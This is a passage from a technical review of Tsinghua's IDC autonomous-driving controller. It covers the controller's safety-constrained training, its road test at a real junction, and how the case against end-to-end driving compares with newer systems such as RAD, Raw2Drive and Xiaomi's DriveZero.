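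CMPG forms this average once for the driving reward, $J_r$, and once for the violations, $J_c$. It then changes the weights to reduce

$$-J_r(\theta)+\sigma\,|J_c(\theta)|,$$

where the penalty factor $\sigma$ rises in rounds, like $\rho$ in GEP. The violation at each step is zero in a safe state and positive in an unsafe one. Safe states therefore can't offset unsafe ones, and $J_c$ is zero only if the policy avoids violations altogether.

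The way CMPG computes training targets could weaken its treatment of safety. It trains two Q-functions each for rewards and violations, and uses the lower of the two estimates. This is cautious for rewards, because it counteracts a tendency to overestimate. But the published equation applies the same rule to violations, where the lower estimate is more optimistic.

Guan and colleagues call the system "self-evolving", meaning that it can keep improving as it gathers data. However, they trained it on data from the simulator and report no retraining on data from the real car's drives.

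### Encoding any number of road users

The 2022 system also refined the summed encoding. Adding up road users with equal weight treats a distant parked van like a pedestrian in front of the bumper. Attention-based encoding gives each one a weight:

$$s=\Big[\sum_{j=1}^{M}w_j\,h(x_j),\;x\Big],\qquad \sum_{j=1}^{M}w_j=1$$

Here $x_j$ describes road user $j$, the network $h$ turns that description into a list of features, and $x$ holds everything else, such as the car's own motion and the traffic light. The software sets the weights by averaging the features of all $M$ road users in view and using a second network to compare each road user with that average. The policy and the encoding train together, so a road user receives a large weight if that helps the policy drive better.

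Engineers can also use the weights to see roughly what affects the policy. In a simulated left turn, the car in front had the largest weight while the ego vehicle waited behind it. As an oncoming car approached, the largest weight shifted to that car.

An encoding like this could lose information, for example by giving two different traffic scenes the same summary. Guan and colleagues offer a proof that suitable networks can keep all scenes distinct, but it has a gap. The proof divides each road user's features by that road user's weight, which depends on everyone else in view, but $h$ receives only the one road user as input. Even a complete proof would show only that suitable networks exist, and training might not find them.

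### Thirty-two scenarios with real road users

Guan and colleagues state in the 2022 paper that IDC had previously driven only in virtual traffic. For the new test, they installed it in a Volvo XC60 with DiDi's driving system. The car carried three lidars, seven cameras, a millimetre-wave radar and an ultrasonic radar. IDC used the output of DiDi's perception software, including any errors. The car shared the junction with real vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians.

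The team designed 32 scenarios at one signal-controlled junction about 65 metres across. They varied the manoeuvre, the car's starting state, the traffic lights, the mix of road users and who gave way to whom. Averaged over all scenarios, IDC computed a command in 13.12 milliseconds and the car crossed the junction in 32.19 seconds. There were no collisions, red-light violations or late decisions.

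The paper describes one scenario in detail, an unprotected left turn with six other vehicles, six pedestrians and three cyclists. The team fixed the order of passing beforehand. The first oncoming car would let the vehicle in front of the ego vehicle turn, then drive on without waiting for the ego vehicle. The second oncoming car would slow down and wait. The pedestrians and cyclists would not yield. IDC followed the vehicle in front into the junction, switched to another path and stopped for the first oncoming car. When the second oncoming car yielded, IDC accelerated and changed path again, then stopped for the people on the crossing.

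IDC still had to sense what the others were doing and respond in time, so this was a much harder test than the one with simulated traffic. But the arrangement removes much of the difficulty of an unprotected turn, where two drivers may each be waiting to see what the other will do. Li's group reported an open-road test in 2024, but that test used an end-to-end system.

The test scenarios were not a random sample of traffic, so the 32 runs without a collision don't establish the risk in ordinary driving. Even if the sample had been random, the result would be compatible with a collision risk of up to about 9% per run. The published results also omit how many times a person had to take over, a common measure in road tests.

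The comfort index was 0.62, far below the 1.84 of the 2021 simulations. Part of the improvement may be real, because the 2022 reward penalises abrupt changes in steering and acceleration. But the crossings also took four times as long, and a car that spends much of its time waiting has a low average acceleration.

According to the abstract, the experiments show that training with data made IDC drive better than model-based methods. The road test can't show this, because IDC was the only method tested in the 32 scenarios. A direct test would have been to train the same networks with the model gradient alone and repeat the scenarios.

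### Evaluations by other groups

No group outside Tsinghua appears to have repeated these tests or compared IDC with a system of its own. The survey by Chen and colleagues comes closest to an outside assessment, although three of its five authors also work or study in other Tsinghua departments. Chen and colleagues praise IDC's computing speed and wide applicability, but they rely on results published by Li's group and ran no new tests.

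Two more recent studies of similar problems don't list IDC among their baselines, so their results don't show whether it would do better or worse than the newer systems. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) covers the same three manoeuvres at simulated junctions, with 500 test episodes for each algorithm. It compares its method with general-purpose algorithms, including two that build safety limits into reinforcement learning. *UDMC* (2025) presents a system that, like IDC, makes decisions and computes controls within one optimal control problem. It compares this system with rule-based methods and InterFuser, a learned driving system.

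## Does the case against end-to-end driving hold up?

The case holds up only in part. Since 2021, other groups have trained driving networks with one reward for many manoeuvres, using large amounts of hardware to do it quickly. This weakens two of the objections Guan and colleagues raised. Their objections about safety and interpretability are still valid, but they also apply in part to IDC.

### The 2021 argument

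Guan and colleagues argue against both existing approaches. In the decomposed scheme, the modules run in sequence and the prediction module forecasts each road user separately, so heavy traffic slows the whole chain. Search-based planners such as A* are faster than those that solve an optimisation problem, but they produce coarse paths and can barely account for moving obstacles. The rules for choosing manoeuvres take engineers a lot of work and still miss rare situations.

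Li and his colleagues object that end-to-end reinforcement learning requires engineers to tune a complicated reward by hand for each task, balancing progress, comfort and collisions. Safety is only one part of the score, so a policy can accept some risk of a crash in return for faster driving. Training converges slowly, and the finished network's outputs are hard to interpret. These problems make each other worse because an engineer can't easily tell whether the reward, the training or the network is at fault when a policy misbehaves, and every attempted fix requires another long training run.

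The criticism drew partly on the group's own experience. One system that Guan and colleagues discuss drove on a simulated two-lane highway and needed separate rewards for choosing a manoeuvre and for each of three manoeuvres. Another, by Guan, coordinated only eight cars at a junction. In the IDC tests, the model-free learner collided 31 times, which also illustrates the safety objection, though its reward was unusually crude.

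The 2021 paper uses "end-to-end" for policies that start from perception results, and by that definition IDC's actor is itself close to an end-to-end policy. IDC differs in its candidate paths, written constraints, use of formulas in training and safety shield. The argument against end-to-end driving has little bearing on networks that start from camera images. The main question for those networks is whether perception should be a separate module, and IDC is built on the assumption that it should be.

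IDC also shares some of end-to-end driving's weaknesses. Engineers still choose the safety distances, the expected speeds and the weights in its cost function. Training turns the constraints into penalties, and the policy has no strict safety guarantee. Its clearest advantage is that training needs little computing power. Guan and colleagues used one computer with a 50-core processor.

### What the interpretability claim covers

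Guan and colleagues call IDC interpretable largely because the networks approximate a problem written down in advance, so an engineer can check them against MPC. Separating path choice from tracking also helps. If the car ends up in the wrong lane, the engineer can tell from the critic's scores whether the software chose the wrong path or the actor failed to follow the right one.

This is more than most learned policies offer. If the car brakes hard in the middle of a junction, an engineer can compute the predicted movements from that moment and find which distance limit the car would have broken by driving on.

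However, a comparison with MPC can reveal an error without explaining it. If the solver brakes and the actor accelerates, the training data may have lacked similar situations, the penalty may have been too small, or the network may have fitted that region badly, and engineers can't tell which from the network's weights. Some disagreements aren't the actor's errors. A car turning across traffic can often pass either in front of an oncoming vehicle or behind it, and each option may be better than any small variation on it. A solver such as Ipopt starts from a guess and improves it, so it can settle on the worse option.

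Agreement with MPC is also limited evidence, because it means only that the network solved the problem as written, which may describe good driving poorly. Under the 2021 constraints, for example, passing another vehicle with the circle centres 5.1 metres apart is no worse than passing it at 20 metres, even if the close pass makes the other driver brake. Comparing the network with MPC also can't expose errors in the constant-speed forecast, because both use it.

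An end-to-end system can offer a different kind of explanation. In March 2020, Chen, Li and Tomizuka submitted *Interpretable End-to-End Urban Autonomous Driving With Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which describes a policy trained on camera and lidar images in the CARLA simulator. The system compresses recent images into a latent state, a short list of numbers that summarises the situation, and the policy uses that list to choose an action. A second network decodes the same list into a bird's-eye picture of the road, the route and the surrounding vehicles.

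The decoded picture helped explain individual crashes. In one, it left out a vehicle that the car hit at a junction. In another, it showed the other vehicle entirely in its own lane, when that vehicle was partly in the car's lane. The researchers suggested that low image resolution caused the first error and a lack of similar training examples the second. IDC can't provide this kind of explanation, because it receives its list of road users from separate perception software.

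The decoded picture explains less about why the system chose an action. If the picture is correct and the car still crashes, the engineer has to look for the fault in an ordinary policy network. Chen, Li and Tomizuka measured an average pixel error of 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1 over 10,000 test frames. But a missing car changes only a small share of the picture's 4,096 pixels, so the average error can be low even when the picture makes this dangerous omission.

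China's plan for a new safety standard in 2027 gives manufacturers a practical reason to care about such explanations. A company can more easily defend its system's behaviour to a regulator if it can trace a bad decision to a missed vehicle, a wrong forecast or a badly chosen limit.

### What end-to-end training offers

Chen, Li and Tomizuka argued against modular driving a year before the IDC preprint. They claimed that hand-written rules make cars too cautious, that engineers may have to redesign the rules for each new setting, and that the modules depend on one another so heavily that the system becomes expensive to maintain.

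Joint training addresses this last problem. Engineers usually train a perception module to locate objects accurately, whether or not an error affects the driving. But misplacing a cyclist just ahead by half a metre matters far more than misplacing a parked car across the road by the same distance. If engineers train the whole system together, they also use driving errors to adjust the perception network, which can learn to be most accurate about the objects that matter most for driving.

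A chain of modules also loses information. The short list of numbers that IDC's actor receives leaves out cues such as a driver's wave or a pedestrian's glance over the shoulder. A network that receives the images can at least learn to use these cues.

The third attraction is that more data can improve the system without anyone writing new rules. Most end-to-end systems learn by imitating recorded human driving, but Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *RAD* that a network trained this way may learn a shortcut, such as continuing the car's past motion. Small errors also carry the car into situations the human drivers never encountered, where the network has nothing to copy. Reinforcement learning can address both problems because the policy learns from the results of its own actions.

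### Learning from sensors by trial and error

RAD's developers, at Huazhong University of Science and Technology and the chip company Horizon Robotics, train the system in three stages. It first learns to recognise the road layout and other road users from labelled data. It then learns to imitate human drivers from 2,000 hours of their driving. Finally, it practises by reinforcement learning in 3,968 digital copies of real, risky traffic scenes. The developers built these copies with 3D Gaussian splatting, which uses recordings of a scene to render it from new viewpoints.

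In tests on 337 other scenes, RAD had a collision ratio of 0.089 (about 30 collisions), against 0.270 (about 91) for the best imitation-trained competitor. Part of this gap comes from other differences between the systems, since RAD's ratio was still only 0.229 when Gao and colleagues used only imitation in its final stage. The ratio was 0.143 with only reinforcement learning, and the best result came from four steps of reinforcement learning for each step of imitation.

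RAD's reward consists of penalties for hitting moving objects, hitting fixed objects, straying from the human driver's path and pointing too far away from it. The same four penalties apply to every manoeuvre, which answers the objection that each task needs its own reward. But the design of the reward still matters a great deal, since the collision ratio rose to 0.238 without the penalty for hitting moving objects. The simulated traffic replays recorded movements and doesn't react to the car, so RAD can't learn how other drivers respond to it, and in this respect its training is no more realistic than IDC's forecast.

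In *Raw2Drive*, Yang, Jia and colleagues (2025) try to speed up learning. They cite an earlier attempt to learn from camera images that needed about 50 million steps and 57 days. Their own system uses two world models, networks that predict how a situation will develop after a given action. The first receives exact information from the simulator about the road and other vehicles, and a policy learns to drive in the situations it predicts. The second receives camera images and motion-sensor data, and is trained to match the first model's internal states. The final policy then learns from the second model's states, while the first model supplies the rewards. The whole process takes 64 GPU-days, equivalent to one graphics processor running for 64 days.

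On Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short simulated routes with one difficult situation each, Raw2Drive completed 50.24% without a violation and within the time limit, compared with 35.01% for the best imitation method. An expert policy that received exact information from the simulator completed 85.41%, so most of Raw2Drive's failures probably come from difficulty extracting the right information from images. This supports IDC's choice to learn driving from a compact description of the scene, although on a real road that description would contain errors too.

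Raw2Drive did much worse on CARLA's official long routes, which are 7 to 10 kilometres. It covered 9% of the distance on one set and 6% on the other, while the expert covered 78% and 99%. Yang, Jia and colleagues object that these tests stop when a crash blocks the road, so an early failure leaves every later situation untested. That makes the long routes a poor measure of individual skills, but a passenger could still fairly mark down the whole trip for an early crash.

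### DriveZero: separate training, then one network

*DriveZero* (2026), a technical report by Hao He, Haisong Liu and colleagues at the carmaker Xiaomi, takes the separation of perception and driving further. Its action model, DriveRL, learns only from structured information, such as the positions of road users and a map. Its perception model learns from images by reproducing the outputs of four existing vision networks, without labelled driving data. In a final step called distillation, the team trains a camera-only planner, DriveZero, to reproduce the paths that DriveRL would drive.

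If a serious safety event occurs, DriveRL receives a penalty and the run ends. At every other step, its reward is

$$\text{reward}=b+\frac{q_1\,q_2\,q_3\,q_4\,q_5\,q_6}{110}$$

Here $b$ is a one-time bonus for reaching the goal and is zero at every other step. The six scores $q_1$ to $q_6$ run from 0 to 1 and measure safety, rule-following and comfort. The number of steps in a full run is 110. Because the formula multiplies the scores, a single low score makes the product low. If five scores are 1 and the sixth is 0.1, the product is 0.1, whereas the average would be 0.85.

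Engineers still designed this reward, but they used it for more than 900,000 recorded scenes instead of writing a separate one for each manoeuvre. The Xiaomi team also cites *CaRL* (2025), by Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, as evidence that simple rewards are enough when the simulation is large. The 2021 objection to task-specific rewards looks much weaker now. The safety objection still applies, because a crash only lowers the total reward that training tries to increase.

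The training took about 21 hours, but it used 96 graphics processors running 196,608 simulated worlds at once. Over 2,400 updates, that allows for roughly 52 billion steps of a fifth of a second, or about 330 years of driving. DriveRL shows that slow learning no longer rules out reinforcement learning for a company with enough hardware. But it still needed a lot of experience, so a university group might prefer IDC's use of explicit formulas.

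*DriveZero* also contains evidence on the decomposed scheme. On a standard set of scenarios from nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded traffic, the rule-based planner PDM-Closed scored 92.84 out of 100 and DriveRL scored 95.16. On a harder set, the scores were 65.08 and 89.97. In both tests, the other vehicles followed their recorded movements. The results fit the 2021 claim that rules work well in ordinary situations but poorly in unusual ones, although the evidence comes from the Xiaomi team's own comparison with a single rule-based planner.

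The camera-only planner's best-known result comes from NAVSIM, which scores short planned movements in recorded scenes. The version with extra simulated training data scored 95.3, and the human drivers scored 94.8. The parts of the score show where the difference came from:

| Measure (higher is better) | Human driver | DriveZero, extra data | DriveRL, exact inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding collisions | 100 | 99.2 | 99.8 |
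| Staying on drivable road | 100 | 99.4 | 99.9 |
| Keeping a safe time gap | 100 | 97.3 | 99.1 |
| Progress | 87.5 | 92.5 | 91.5 |
| Overall | 94.8 | 95.3 | 95.8 |

DriveZero outscored the human drivers because it made more progress, but it did slightly worse on all three safety measures. NAVSIM also doesn't let the planner drive on after a mistake and deal with the results. HUGSIM, a benchmark that does, was much harder. DriveZero covered 54.5% of the route on average and scored 46.6 out of 100. The extra data had raised that score from 39.4, which supports the claim that end-to-end systems improve with data.

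The real-vehicle test was closer to IDC's design than the term "end-to-end" suggests. Xiaomi's team put DriveRL, not the camera-only planner, on a small fleet, and separate detection, mapping and navigation modules supplied its inputs. This is end-to-end only in the 2021 paper's sense. The team demonstrated the car on a crowded city road but did not report the distance driven, collision rate or number of takeovers.

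DriveRL's critic resembles IDC's critic too, but it gives a separate estimate for each part of the reward. An engineer can therefore see whether a low value comes from an expected collision or from poor comfort, which isn't possible with IDC's single predicted cost. In an optional search, the software tries up to 64 first actions, predicts five steps ahead for each and uses the critic to estimate the rewards after that. It replaces the policy's action only if another scores clearly better. IDC's shield also predicts five steps ahead, but it checks fixed distance limits. DriveRL's search compares expected rewards and can't rule out an unsafe action.

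### Li's own position

Li has supported both end-to-end learning and IDC at different times. The 2020 paper with Chen and Tomizuka presented end-to-end learning as a way to overcome the limits of modular driving. A year later, the IDC paper presented IDC as an alternative to end-to-end learning, whose policies it described as too hard to interpret for use in real cars.

In January 2025, Li said that insufficient safety was the core problem and that the industry had converged on end-to-end learning. He added that an end-to-end driving system does not have to be a single black box. His group's system, iDrive, had three stages.

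In April 2026, Li said that end-to-end training had become vital for machines that act in the physical world, according to *Smart EV 2026* (2026), a report from the Chinese car-industry news site Gasgoo. He named data, computing power and immature algorithms as China's main obstacles, and gave priority to efficient algorithms that would reduce the need for data and computing power. Gasgoo also reports that Tsinghua had promoted a two-stage end-to-end approach since 2018, combining simulated and real driving data, and that in 2024 the team carried out China's first open-road test of an end-to-end model made entirely of neural networks.

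Tsinghua University's *Institute of Intelligent Vehicles and Smart Mobility* (2025) gives partial support, describing end-to-end work that reached vehicles from the carmaker GAC and Horizon Robotics and led to open-road testing. It doesn't mention iDrive, and neither Tsinghua nor Gasgoo reports how far the cars drove or how often a person took over. Neither account mentions IDC, so they don't establish that the later system used any part of it.

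Li may have changed his mind. The IDC paper lists end-to-end driving among the approaches that IDC was meant to improve on, which supports this reading. Or he may have consistently preferred neural networks with a visible internal structure, trained largely in simulation. The 2020 paper, IDC, and his remark that end-to-end driving need not be a black box all fit this second reading.

The second reading fits the record better, mainly because the 2021 paper criticised a narrower kind of system than the ones Li now promotes. However, this reading relies partly on Li's own account in 2026 of what began in 2018, and he uses terms loosely there. The "stages" may be parts of the software or periods of training, and their number changed from three to two between the speeches. Even on this reading, his work changed in one important respect, because IDC left perception to other software, while an open-road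 system made entirely of neural networks has to learn perception too.
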